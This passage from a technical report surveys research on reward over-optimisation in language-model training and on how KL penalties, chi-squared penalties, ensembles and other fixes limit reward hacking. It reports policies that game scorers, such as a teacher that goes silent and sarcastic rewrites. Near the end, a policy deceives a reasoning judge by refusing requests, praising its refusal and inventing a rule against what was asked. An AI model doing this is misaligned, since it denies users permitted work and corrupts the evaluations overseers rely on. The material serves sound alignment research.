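| 10,000,000 | one in 10¹⁴ | 0.01% | 0.0022 | 2,000 |

The gain grows a hundredfold from the first row to the last while the KL divergence shrinks. With a light tail, the KL divergence grows with the gain. If the base model's rewards exceeded x with probability e^(−x), making rewards above 1,000 appear 1% of the time would add 10 to the mean reward at a KL divergence of 9.9 nats. Making rewards above 100,000 appear 0.1% of the time would add 100 at about 100 nats.

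Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that, for any heavy-tailed reward, any target M and any ε above zero, some policy has a mean reward above M and a KL divergence below ε. Their construction raises the probability of rewards above t to c/t, which adds at least about c to the mean. The KL divergence is then roughly (c/t)·log(1/p), where p is the base probability of exceeding t. With a heavy tail, log(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence goes to zero as t increases. The result applies to language models because the reward depends only on the finished text and any distribution over finished texts corresponds to some policy.

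This does not improve the true objective. In the last row of the table, 99.99% of the output is what the base model would have written. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if true quality is light-tailed, its average cannot change much when the KL divergence is close to zero. They call this failure catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

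For light-tailed errors they have a more hopeful theorem. If the reward is the true quality plus an error, the two are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then lowering β makes the optimal policy's true quality rise without limit. (Strictly, the tails must fall faster than every exponential, as those of a bell curve do, because otherwise there is no optimal policy at small β.)

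The independence assumption is essential, as one of their examples shows. Quality follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scorer adds an error with mean 0 and standard deviation 2 to middling texts, those with quality between −1 and 1, and scores all others exactly right. About one text in 800 is middling and scores above 6, while only about one in a billion scores above 6 because its quality is that high. Selecting for high scores therefore yields mediocre texts, even though the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. A safety classifier could fail in the same way if its largest errors occurred on bland or evasive rewrites.

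Kwa and colleagues also measured the tails of two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 texts written by a Llama 7B chat model with Starling. The reward distributions were roughly bell-shaped, except for Starling's on random tokens, which was ambiguous. The best sequence they found by adversarial search scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but the chat model gave it a log-probability of −1,340. A policy that wrote this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.4 nats and gain only about 0.02 in mean reward. These reward models therefore do not seem to be heavy-tailed, although a stronger search might find worse cases. Over-optimisation still occurs with reward models, and Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because errors and quality are not independent.

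If the reward is the safe-class probability s, the heavy-tail theorem does not apply, because s can't exceed 1. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, limits the rise in the mean of s to √(KL/2), which is 0.033 at the 0.0022 nats in the last row of the table. The theorem doesn't apply to log s either, because log s is never above zero. This rules out large gains at almost no KL divergence, but it doesn't rule out errors that need only a few nats and a small advantage in s.

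The log-odds have no upper limit, so their tail depends on how often the classifier scores the base model's texts very close to 1. Each additional 9 in s, as in 0.99, 0.999 and 0.9999, adds about 2.3 to the log-odds. If each additional 9 cuts the number of texts to a tenth, the tail is exponential, which counts as light. If the proportional drop keeps shrinking, so that almost as many texts reach eleven nines as ten, the tail is heavy. Even with an exponential tail, there can still be no optimal policy, as happens at every β up to 1 when s is spread evenly between 0 and 1.

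A real classifier reads texts of limited length, so its log-odds have a maximum and their tail cannot strictly be heavy. The penalty can still fail if the scores behave as if heavy-tailed over the range that the policy can reach. Capping the log-odds, or using s instead, rules this out. Kwa and colleagues warn that capping can distort a reward when real gains and losses are heavy-tailed, as in stock trading. This matters less for a rewriter, because one harmless text is not a thousand times safer than another.

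The cap has to apply to each text's reward, not to the average. Kwa and colleagues argue that applying a bounded function to the average reward is counterproductive. Once the average is high, raising it further adds almost nothing to the objective, and the best remaining way to improve the objective is to reduce the KL divergence by making extreme texts rarer but more extreme. They also expect problems with programs that adjust β to reach a target KL divergence. A policy at its target can gain reward by making its occasional hacks more extreme, and it can stay at the target by letting the quality of its ordinary texts decline.

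### A base model that has to allow for the unexpected

A base model learns by imitating human writers. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a policy can stay close to the base model without staying close to the writers. Training the base model to imitate well makes KL(writers‖base model) small, but this divergence gives little weight to text that writers never produce. If people never return an empty rewrite, and the base model does so 1% of the time but otherwise matches them, the divergence is only 0.01 nats. A policy identical to this base model incurs no KL penalty, but KL(policy‖writers) is infinite.

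A careful predictor will make such mistakes in unfamiliar situations. For example, one hypothesis about human editors is that they always rewrite a comment faithfully. Another is that they do so until they meet a comment written entirely in emoji, and from then on answer every comment with "Thank you for sharing". If the data contains no all-emoji comments, both hypotheses fit it equally well, and more data of the same kind will not change their relative weights. If the second hypothesis began with a thousandth of the weight of the first, it still has that after a million comments. When the first emoji comment arrives, the predictor must therefore give the stock phrase a probability of about 0.1%. A policy that always writes the phrase from then on adds about 6.9 nats of KL divergence on that first comment. Each repetition makes the second hypothesis more plausible, so the predictor gives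 the phrase a higher probability, and further repetitions add almost no divergence.

Cohen and colleagues prove a general version for Solomonoff induction, an idealised predictor that considers every computable hypothesis. A hypothesis whose program is n bits long starts with a weight of 2^(−n), so simpler hypotheses start with more weight. Any hypothesis about the writers can be altered by adding an instruction to switch, after some event that has never happened before, to a policy with nearly the highest possible reward. The program can find this policy by search instead of storing it, so the addition needs only enough bits to describe the event, the reward function and a number that sets when the search stops, plus a constant. If this takes 30 bits, the altered hypothesis keeps at least about a billionth of the original's weight. A policy that earns nearly the maximum reward after the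 event is then within about 21 nats of the base model, however long it runs and however carefully the original writers behaved.

More training data hardly helps. The simplest event that has not yet happened becomes harder to describe as the data grow, but Cohen and colleagues prove that its complexity increases more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

They tested part of the argument by training a language model to play a teacher in conversation with a student. Mixtral-8x7B wrote the student's replies and served as the teacher's base model. A sentiment classifier scored each reply from 0 to 1, and the teacher received these scores as reward until the transcript reached 256 tokens. With every fixed KL coefficient they tried, either the reward outweighed the penalty once the policy found a high-scoring strategy, or the penalty was so strong that the policy learned nothing.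 They therefore built a policy network that cannot exceed a set KL divergence over the whole conversation, and trained it with limits of 10 and 20 nats.

With 20 nats of KL divergence, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student's replies were then empty too, and an empty reply counted as neutral, which received a reward of 0.5. The teacher also changed from double to single line spacing, which left room for more replies. Most of the divergence came from the first few empty messages, because after those the base model gave further empty messages a high probability. With 10 nats, the teacher did much the same, but less consistently. As judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the base model's conversations over those of the 10-nat teachers 85% of the time and over those of the 20-nat teachers 89% of the time.

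If a policy always shows some behaviour and is within 10 nats of the base model, the base model shows that behaviour at least once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers respond to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with repeated silence even that often. If they are right, the policy was further from human teachers than from the base model, as the theory predicts. When conversations were longer but the limits stayed the same, silence was about as frequent under the 10-nat limit and more frequent under the 20-nat limit, so the total KL divergence is more informative about a policy than the average per token.

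The experiment leaves some of the theory untested. In the proof, the policy is simple because it maximises the reward, but silence is simple for a different reason. Cohen and colleagues also discarded one of the four 10-nat runs because it had learned too little, so the results describe runs in which optimisation succeeded. The reward's zero point also made silence more rewarding. The teacher could influence the number of replies, so shifting the zero changes which policy is best. If neutral replies had earned 0 instead of 0.5, a silent conversation would have earned nothing.

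A rewriter that gets one score per comment cannot collect rewards this way, and its text ends after a few dozen tokens. But the refusals mentioned earlier work like the teacher's silence on a smaller scale. If the base model begins a rewrite with "I'm sorry, but" 2% of the time, always beginning with those words adds 3.9 nats to the KL divergence, and the rest of the refusal adds little more.

Cohen and colleagues propose fixing this with a pessimistic base model. It gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible hypothesis gives it, and assigns the remaining probability to requesting human help, which for a rewriter could mean passing the comment to a moderator. If one such hypothesis rules out the stock phrase, the base model gives the phrase zero probability, and no policy with a finite KL divergence from that model can write it. They prove that, with high probability,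 a KL limit measured from this model is at least as strict as one measured from the human writers. The proposal remains theoretical because nobody knows how to compute such a model at scale. An ensemble of models could approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible.

### What a training run can reach

These results all concern optimal policies or worst cases, and training reaches neither exactly. Kwa and colleagues say that their low-KL policies are one family among many with high rewards. They expect that under an ordinary penalty the reward and the KL divergence will more often grow together, which may leave room for real improvement.

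Sampling supports the objection in the heavy-tailed case. In a run of 1,000 steps with 512 samples each, a policy that stays near the base model has a 40% chance of producing at least one reward above the first threshold in the table. The chance is 0.005% for the second threshold, and the third is unreachable.

The objection is weaker for the other two failures. Sarcasm at a rate of 1% appears in almost every batch, and Cohen and colleagues' teachers learned to stay silent with ordinary PPO. The worst-case bounds are also not merely pessimistic. Training moves probability towards high-scoring texts, and overrated texts are among the highest-scoring, so the classifier's errors don't average out as they mostly would if the policy chose texts without regard to their scores.

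### Chi-squared penalties

One proposed repair replaces the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence (χ²) from Tang and colleagues' bound. Both are averages over the texts the policy writes. A text that the policy writes a thousand times as often as the base model counts as 6.9 in the KL average and 999 in the χ² average. If the policy moves entirely onto sarcasm, which the base model writes 1% of the time, KL is 4.6 and χ² is 99. If it moves entirely onto the one-in-a-billion exploit, KL is 20.7 and χ² is about a billion.

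*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) compares how far two penalties let the optimal policy move. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the KL penalty lets the ratio π/π0 reach about exp(R/β), while a penalty that combines KL with half of χ² limits it to about 1 + R/β. At R = 1 and β = 0.01, these limits are about 10⁴³ and 101. The next table makes the same comparison for the two errors in the report's examples, with β multiplying either KL or half of χ². The exploit scores 0.1 more than a sound rewrite, and the sarcasm scores 0.09 more.

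| β | Rare exploit, KL | Rare exploit, χ² | Sarcasm, KL | Sarcasm, χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 in 135 million | 1 in 330 million | 6% | 3% |
| 0.01 | 0.002% | 1 in 90 million | 99% | 10% |
| 0.0019 | over 99.99% | 1 in 19 million | over 99.99% | 48% |

The χ² penalty nearly eliminates the rare exploit while still allowing useful learning. In the earlier example with hard labels and a base model that writes safe rewrites 60% of the time, the share of safe rewrites could reach 100% at any β below 0.6. The penalty only delays the common error as β falls, and below about β = 0.0009 the optimal policy writes only sarcasm.

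Huang and colleagues also give an example in which the data cannot reveal the error in the learned reward. Half the time, the base model writes a decent answer with a true reward of 0.5. It writes each of two rare answers with probability 1/(2n), and otherwise writes a worthless one. One rare answer is worth 1 and the other 0, but a training set of n comparisons may well contain neither, so the learned reward may swap their values. If it does, then with n = 1,000 and β = 0.05 the KL-penalised optimum writes the worthless rare answer 96% of the time and has a true reward of 0.02. Under the combined penalty, the optimum writes that answer 0.5% of the time and has a true reward of 0.497. Much of this gap comes from the choice of β, since the KL-penalised optimum has a true reward of 0.47 at β = 0.15. However, Huang and colleagues prove that, in examples of this type, the loss shrinks far more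 slowly under the KL penalty than under the combined penalty as the data grow, even with the best β.

χPO trains a policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The trained policy provably does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well, assuming bounded rewards, a standard model of human preferences and a policy network that can represent the optimum. The proof doesn't cover a rewriter trained online against a fixed classifier, but the argument about how errors grow with χ² still applies.

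Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from a quantity that an engineer can estimate, which is the correlation ρ between the proxy and true rewards on the base model's texts. If both rewards are measured in standard deviations, they prove that

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²)·χ²))/ρ

Suppose 59% of the base model's rewrites are sound and score s = 0.90, 40% are abusive and score s = 0.10, and 1% are sarcastic and score s = 0.99. Human judges accept only the sound ones. The classifier's scores then have a correlation of 0.97 with the judges' verdicts, which most engineers would consider excellent. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider the guarantee too loose and derive a tighter one by calculating the worst true reward consistent with the correlation. The table gives both bounds in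 standard deviations.

| Policy writes only | Proxy gain | χ² | Laidlaw and colleagues' bound | Liu and colleagues' bound | Actual true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound rewrites | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Sarcasm | 1.04 | 99 | −1.22 | −1.20 | −1.20 |

The classifier's average score is higher for the sarcastic policy, but both bounds favour the sound one. An engineer who found a positive bound would also know, without seeing the true reward, that training had helped. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that the theorem does not guarantee that a policy with a positive bound exists.

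The formula's weak point is ρ, the correlation between the scores and the human verdicts. If human judges rate 100 of the base model's rewrites, there is a 37% chance that the sample contains no sarcasm. The scores then match the verdicts perfectly, the estimated correlation is 1, and the formula sets the penalty to zero. The correlation also doesn't cover texts with zero base probability, where, as Liu and colleagues note, the true reward could be arbitrarily bad.

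Laidlaw and colleagues tried both penalties on a language model trained with a small reward model, using a larger reward model as the true objective. With the best coefficient for each, the median true reward over five runs was 16.94 with χ² and 16.81 with KL, compared with 16.37 for the base model and 9.16 after training with no penalty. The benefit of having some penalty is much clearer than the benefit of choosing χ² over KL. The difference between the two penalties is about half the standard deviation of the KL runs (0.27), so it is weak evidence that χ² leads to better text. The χ² runs varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.07.

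A χ² penalty is also hard to estimate, because the ratio π/π0 for a whole text is a product over its tokens. If a good 50-token rewrite differs from the base model by 0.3 nats per token, the ratio is over 3 million, and a few such samples can dominate a batch. For the 138-nat gibberish in the earlier example, the ratio is about 10⁶⁰, which is too large for a 32-bit floating-point number.

Replacing KL with another divergence can also make matters worse. Cohen and colleagues show that a limit on total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, lets the policy put all of its added probability on actions that maximise the proxy reward. This is true even if the base model is a perfect copy of the human writers. A KL penalty at least prevents the policy from doing anything to which the base model assigns zero probability.

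### Changing the reward instead

Under either penalty, the classifier still gives sarcasm 0.99. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) object that penalties only limit how far a policy can optimise the same faulty proxy. They propose changing the reward to reflect its uncertainty. For a given prompt, they consider every set of rewards that differs from the proxy's by at most δ in total. Distributionally robust optimisation, an established approach, maximises the worst average reward across these sets. They consider this too cautious and instead minimise the worst regret, which is how far a policy's average reward falls short of the best policy's under the same rewards.

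The worst case for the policy is then a change that adds all of δ to a single text, the one with the highest value of r(y) − δ·π(y). That text scores well, but the policy rarely writes it. Training therefore gives such texts a bonus, and the policy spreads its probability over several high-scoring texts instead of concentrating it on one.

In their test, a separate reward model measured the true reward. During training it peaked at 0.79 with the worst-case approach, at 1.20 with PPO and at 1.27 with GRPO, while minimising the worst regret brought it to 1.43. These are peak values, so an engineer would need a way to recognise the peak and stop there.

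The three library rewrites have scores s of 0.90 (faithful), 0.97 (off-topic) and 0.99 (degenerate), so plain maximisation would always choose the degenerate text. With δ = 0.3, minimising the worst regret gives probabilities of 16%, 39% and 46% respectively. Raising δ further moves all three towards a third. The faithful version never becomes more likely than the others, because the method doesn't use any information about which scores are wrong. With a very large δ, the ideal policy would give every possible string the same probability, and nearly all possible strings are gibberish. The actual program avoids this by using only texts that the policy samples.

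Correcting a systematic error requires new information. If people label the sarcastic rewrites as unsafe and engineers retrain the classifier on those labels, the score for sarcasm might fall from 0.99 to 0.30. At β = 0.01, the optimal policy would then almost never write sarcasm, instead of writing it 99% of the time.

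## Experiments in which the true objective can be measured

To observe over-optimisation, researchers need to measure the true objective at many points during training, and having people judge thousands of texts at each point is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a large "gold" reward model and treated its score as the true objective. They trained a smaller reward model, the proxy, on pairs of texts labelled by the gold model. They then trained the policy on the proxy's score alone and recorded both scores as the KL divergence grew.

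Their gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of replies, and the proxies learned from 90,000 of these comparisons. The policy was a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model already fine-tuned on human demonstrations. Gao and colleagues trained it with PPO and used a KL penalty in only one experiment. They shifted the scores so that the base model averaged zero, and they measured the gold score in standard deviations.

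As training went on, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, levelled off and then fell. Larger proxies led to higher gold scores. More data did too, but only above about 2,000 comparisons, and proxies trained on fewer did little better than chance. Repeating the same data hardly helped. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a validation loss of 0.686 and four passes gave 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 gave 0.655. Guessing would give 0.693.

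A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a better gold score than the smaller policy and gained less from training. However, both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same for both.

### The fitted curve

For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve

R(d) = d·(a − b·log d)

where d is √KL and a and b are fitted constants. (Gao and colleagues call them α and β.) The slope of this curve is a − b·log d − b, so the gold score peaks where

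log d = a/b − 1

The height of the peak is b·d, where d is taken at the peak. The score returns to zero when log d = a/b. At that point d is e times its value at the peak, and the KL divergence is e², or about 7.4, times its value at the peak.

The same value of *a* fitted proxies of every size, and *b* became smaller as the proxies grew. The paper plots the constants without listing them, so this example uses invented values to show the pattern. In it, *a* is 0.4 for both proxies, and *b* is 0.15 for the smaller proxy and 0.12 for the larger.

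| KL (nats) | d | Gold score, smaller proxy | Gold score, larger proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| 28 | 5.3 | 0.79 (peak) | 1.06 |
| 106 | 10.3 | 0.52 | 1.24 (peak) |
| 207 | 14.4 | 0 | 1.15 |
| 300 | 17.3 | −0.48 | 1.00 |

For the smaller proxy, a/b − 1 is 1.67, so the peak is at d = 5.3, or 28 nats. Reducing b by a fifth moves the peak to 106 nats and increases its height by more than half.

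The curve is fairly flat near its peak, whatever the constants are. Stopping at half the best KL divergence loses 5% of the peak gain, stopping at twice the best loses 8%, and stopping at four times the best loses 39%. An engineer therefore needs only a rough estimate of where the peak is, and should stop early when in doubt.

The formula is an empirical fit, which Gao and colleagues chose after trying several others. It cannot be right very close to the base model, where its slope is infinite. They tested their gold-score formula for best-of-n sampling, d·(a − b·d), more severely. Best-of-n sampling draws n replies and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, which gives a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n. They chose this second formula from data up to n = 1,000 (5.9 nats), and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (10 nats).

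With reinforcement learning, the gold score rose and then fell at much higher KL divergences than with best-of-n sampling. A KL divergence that is safe for one method is therefore little evidence of what is safe for another. The shape of the curve does seem to hold for some other methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to policies trained directly on preference pairs, using win rates judged by GPT-4 instead of a gold score. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL.

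### Why the gold score falls

Random noise in the proxy would not be enough to make the gold score fall. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves. Then, on average, the share of any rise in the proxy score that is real equals

Var(quality)/(Var(quality) + Var(noise))

If the two variances are equal, half of each gain in the proxy score is a real gain in the gold score. With errors that don't depend on the text, the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score but never fall. The fall seen in the experiments must therefore come from errors that do depend on the text. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that the policy moves towards texts unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length even when answers are far too long for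 readers.

One remedy is to collect new comparisons from the current policy and retrain the proxy. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, with a new proxy for each, would add b·d·log k to the final gold score. For the smaller proxy in the example, two rounds would raise the score at 28 nats from 0.79 to 1.34. This estimate is probably optimistic because it assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Short rounds also fall in the part of the curve where the formula is least reliable.

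### A penalty that acted like early stopping

In the one experiment with a KL penalty, Gao and colleagues trained the 1.2-billion-parameter policy with several KL coefficients against a proxy of the same size. At a given KL divergence, the penalised runs had higher proxy scores than the run without a penalty, but no higher gold scores. The penalty only made the policy settle closer to the base model, and stopping the unpenalised run earlier would have given the same gold score.

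The higher proxy score agrees with the theory. No policy at the same KL divergence can have a higher proxy reward than the optimum of the penalised objective, because it would then score higher on that objective than the optimum. This argument doesn't involve the true objective, so a higher proxy reward need not improve the true objective, and in this experiment it didn't.

A penalty that acts like early stopping can still be useful. With a suitable β, the policy settles near the peak of the gold score, whereas a run without a penalty continues past the peak until someone stops it. This may explain much of the benefit that Laidlaw and colleagues measured, since they compared the penalised policies with a policy trained without a penalty and did not report what stopping that run early would have achieved. But choosing β well, like choosing when to stop, requires knowing where the gold score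 peaks.

Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they mostly used PPO's default settings. PPO limits each update, which restrained even the run without a penalty. They could not explain why this indirect restraint seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty.

Later experiments suggest that the gold score depends on more than the KL divergence. Ackermann and colleagues compared their reference resets with a schedule that divides β by the round number. The two methods have the same optimum in each round if the earlier rounds have converged. The schedule did clearly better than a fixed β, and resets did better still. Training longer between resets also improved the trade-off between gold score and KL divergence, which would be impossible if every method followed the same curve.

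*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that a KL penalty controls how far the policy moves but not in which direction. It proposes SignCert-PO, a method that suppresses updates where the reward model is unreliable. On a summarisation task with a 1-billion-parameter policy, raising the penalty coefficient β kept the policy closer to the base model but limited exploration, and SignCert-PO reached a higher peak gold score than any of the penalised runs. The method's inventors ran this comparison themselves, but the result fits the formula for the optimal policy, in which a larger β weakens a wrong preference without reversing it.

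### A curve drawn by human judges

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, had already found a similar rise and fall with people as judges. They trained policies to summarise Reddit posts, using PPO with a range of KL coefficients, and asked people to compare the results with the summaries that the posters had written. A little optimisation improved the summaries, but with more, human preference fell while the reward model predicted further improvement. Eventually its scores were anti-correlated with human preferences. One of the policies had a KL divergence of 250 nats from the base model.

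Every policy on this curve was trained with a KL penalty, so a penalty gives no protection if its coefficient is too small. The experiment cannot confirm or refute the early-stopping result, because it included no penalty-free runs stopped at the same KL divergences.

The study also shows that an accurate scorer can have an exploitable fault. When people made small improvements to summaries, the larger of the final reward models scored the improved version higher 82.8% of the time, and a separate group of human judges preferred it 84.1% of the time. But when the improvement made the summary shorter, those rates fell to 62.6% for the reward model and 76.4% for people. A policy can therefore raise its reward by writing longer summaries, and the trained policies did write longer ones. Adjusting for length lowered their preference rate against the reference summaries by about 5 percentage points.

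Stiennon and colleagues also used best-of-n sampling to optimise ROUGE, an older metric that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. ROUGE was a worse proxy for quality than their reward models, and quality peaked earlier and at a much lower level when they optimised it.

### Limits on optimisation, and how much the data allow

Constrained optimisation replaces the penalty with a fixed limit. The limit can apply to the KL divergence or to the proxy score, so that training stops raising the score once it no longer indicates quality. Moskovitz and colleagues proposed a constrained method in 2023. *PIRA* (2025), a paper on training reward models, argues that constraints of this general kind often leave some of the policy's potential unused.

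A limit on the KL divergence has the same optimum as a penalty with the right β, so it cannot improve the gold score at a given KL divergence either, but it lets an engineer set the divergence directly. A limit on the proxy score may be easier to transfer between training methods, because Gao and colleagues found that the relationship between proxy and gold scores was similar for reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, although the KL divergences were very different.

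Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive how large a KL limit the training data can support. They suppose that the true rewards of the possible replies follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and that all knowledge of these rewards comes from M comparisons. For a KL limit of K, they prove that

gain ≤ σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the probability that a given reply suits a given prompt. The part with K comes from a standard inequality, which shows that the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. The smallest value of this expression is σ√(2K), the same square root that holds for optimal policies close to the base model. The other part comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M replies, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, and the comparisons reveal nothing about any other reply. A policy can therefore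 gain no more than it would by always picking the best of those.

When K is larger than log(1 + 2pM), additional KL divergence can still raise the proxy score but does not raise the bound on the true gain. Doubling the data raises this threshold by only about 0.7 nats. Going from a thousand relevant replies to a million raises the largest possible gain from 3.7σ to 5.3σ.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction on much larger models than those used in 2022. The gold model had 70 billion parameters, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained each size of proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling reached. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for √M. A line in log M explained 99.0%, too close to √(log M) for the experiment to distinguish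 them. For the larger proxies, √(log M) fitted better than log M.

Reweighting sampled replies by exp(r/β), which approximates the optimal policy under a KL penalty, gave similar results. None of the experiments trained a policy by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning uses more KL divergence for the same gain, so a limit of a few nats from this theory would probably be too strict for PPO. The theory also treats the replies' rewards as independent, but training a real scorer on one insult also affects its scores for similar ones.

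### Several reward models instead of one

An ensemble is meant to correct the proxy by combining several scorers and lowering the reward when they disagree. Suppose three safety classifiers give a sound rewrite 0.90, 0.91 and 0.89, and give a strange string 0.99, 0.95 and 0.40. If the reward is the lowest score, the sound rewrite gets 0.89 and the string gets 0.40. But if all three classifiers rely on insulting words to detect unsafe text, they might give a sarcastic rewrite 0.99, 0.98 and 0.99. Its reward would then be 0.98, which beats the sound rewrite by about as much as it would under a single classifier.

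In 2023, Coste et al. and Eisenstein et al. both studied ensembles of reward models. Eisenstein et al. concluded in their title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking", and *PIRA* also describes the protection as partial.

In the SignCert-PO experiments, policies trained with an ensemble of three 410-million-parameter reward models won 6.1% of comparisons, against 60.0% for SignCert-PO with a single one-billion-parameter reward model. An ensemble of three one-billion-parameter models won 5.9%, so the size of the models does not explain the gap. These results are weak evidence against ensembles in general, because win rates this low may mean that the ensemble runs failed for some other reason, such as poor settings, and because the researchers were comparing ensembles with their own method.

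### Staying close compared with staying varied

The KL penalty does two things at once, which is clear from rewriting it as

−β·KL(π‖π0) = β·H(π) + β·E[log π0(y|x)]

where H is the entropy of the policy, a measure of how varied its outputs are. One term rewards variety, and the other rewards text that the base model finds likely. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, tested whether the entropy term is enough without the base model.

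There is a theoretical reason to doubt it. With an entropy coefficient α, the optimal policy gives each text a probability proportional to exp(r/α), as if the base model wrote every possible string equally often. Suppose α is 0.01, sound rewrites score 0.9 and gibberish scores 0. Each sound rewrite then has about 10³⁹ times the probability of a gibberish string. But there are about 10⁹⁴ strings of twenty tokens, and nearly all are gibberish, so the optimal policy would write almost nothing else. (Çağatan and Akgün divided the entropy term by the length of the text, which makes it weaker than in this example.)

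In one experiment, Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters were trained to summarise Reddit posts. With a KL penalty, training was stable at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. With an entropy term instead of the penalty, all three models over-optimised at that rate. At a tenth of the rate, the smallest and largest models trained stably, but the smallest did about as well without the entropy term, so its stability came from the lower learning rate. The 2.8-billion-parameter model over-optimised with all six entropy coefficients, even at a twentieth of the original rate.

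Çağatan and Akgün attribute the difference to how the two terms respond as the policy moves away from the base model. The KL penalty grows and pulls the policy back, while the entropy term gives a larger reward to any text that the policy has made less likely. The entropy bonus tended to increase in the runs that over-optimised. Reversing the sign of the bonus prevented over-optimisation in the smallest model but not in the middle-sized one.

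These results fit with the early-stopping interpretation. The KL penalty kept the policy within a useful distance of the reference model without anyone having to choose when to stop, but only with a well-chosen coefficient. When Çağatan and Akgün relaxed the penalty, KL-penalised runs also over-optimised. They ran each configuration only once and used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, so chance could partly explain the middle model's odd behaviour.

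Training directly on a fixed set of preference pairs may fail to keep the policy near the base model for another reason. In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) note that such methods over-optimise more than methods that sample from the current policy. They suggest that the regularisation in these methods approximates a KL penalty only near the base model. It acts on texts in the dataset, so it does little to stop the policy from moving probability to other texts.

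### Raising the coefficient to 1.0

*ARMOR* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how strong a KL penalty has to be to stop a decline that has already begun. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems until its score on a separate competition, AIME 2024, peaked. They then continued training from there with no KL penalty and with four penalty strengths, using the best checkpoint as the reference.

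| β | Competition score after the peak |
|---|---|
| 0 | Fell immediately |
| 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 | Fell after a delay |
| 1.0 | Stayed stable but stopped improving |

The only KL coefficient that prevented the decline was a thousand times larger than the 0.001 used for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Using the original base model as the reference made the score fall rapidly.

The reward in this experiment was whether the answer was correct, so the policy had no faulty scorer to exploit. The policy over-optimised by learning behaviours that worked on the training problems but failed on new ones. The result therefore shows that a KL penalty may not preserve what a model has learned, but it does not show how large β must be to stop a policy from exploiting a classifier.

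Huang and colleagues blame the direction of the divergence. Increasing β sharply reduced KL(π‖π0), but KL(π0‖π), which grows when the policy stops writing things the reference would write, fell much more slowly. To fix this, they add one correct answer from the reference model to every training group. They also calculate the probability ratio for a mixture of the policy and the reference, which allows larger updates towards answers that the reference already supports. With these changes, the competition score kept improving. A rewriter could be trained the same way, but a person would have to approve each added rewrite, because a classifier might choose a sarcastic one for every group.

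### A larger gold judge, and policies that deceived it

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, repeated the gold-and-proxy design with current methods. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI that reasons before it gives a score from 0 to 9. The proxies were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. They used GRPO to train policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

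When the proxies gave a score without reasoning first, the results resembled those of 2022. Most policies reached the highest possible proxy score, and all policies ended with severe reward hacking, as measured by the gold judge. Larger proxies delayed the decline in the gold score and raised its peak. A KL penalty did not prevent the reward hacking.

With proxies that had learned to reason from the gold judge's own examples, by contrast, the gold score kept rising, and it rose faster after 700 to 1,000 steps. The researchers inspected more than 100 outputs from the most successful policy and found that it had learned to deceive the judge. In every one, it refused the user's request, wrote a line suggesting that its reply had ended, praised the refusal as correct, and invented a rule that prohibited exactly what the user had asked for. The gold judge still gave high scores after the researchers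 rewrote its instructions to warn against the trick.

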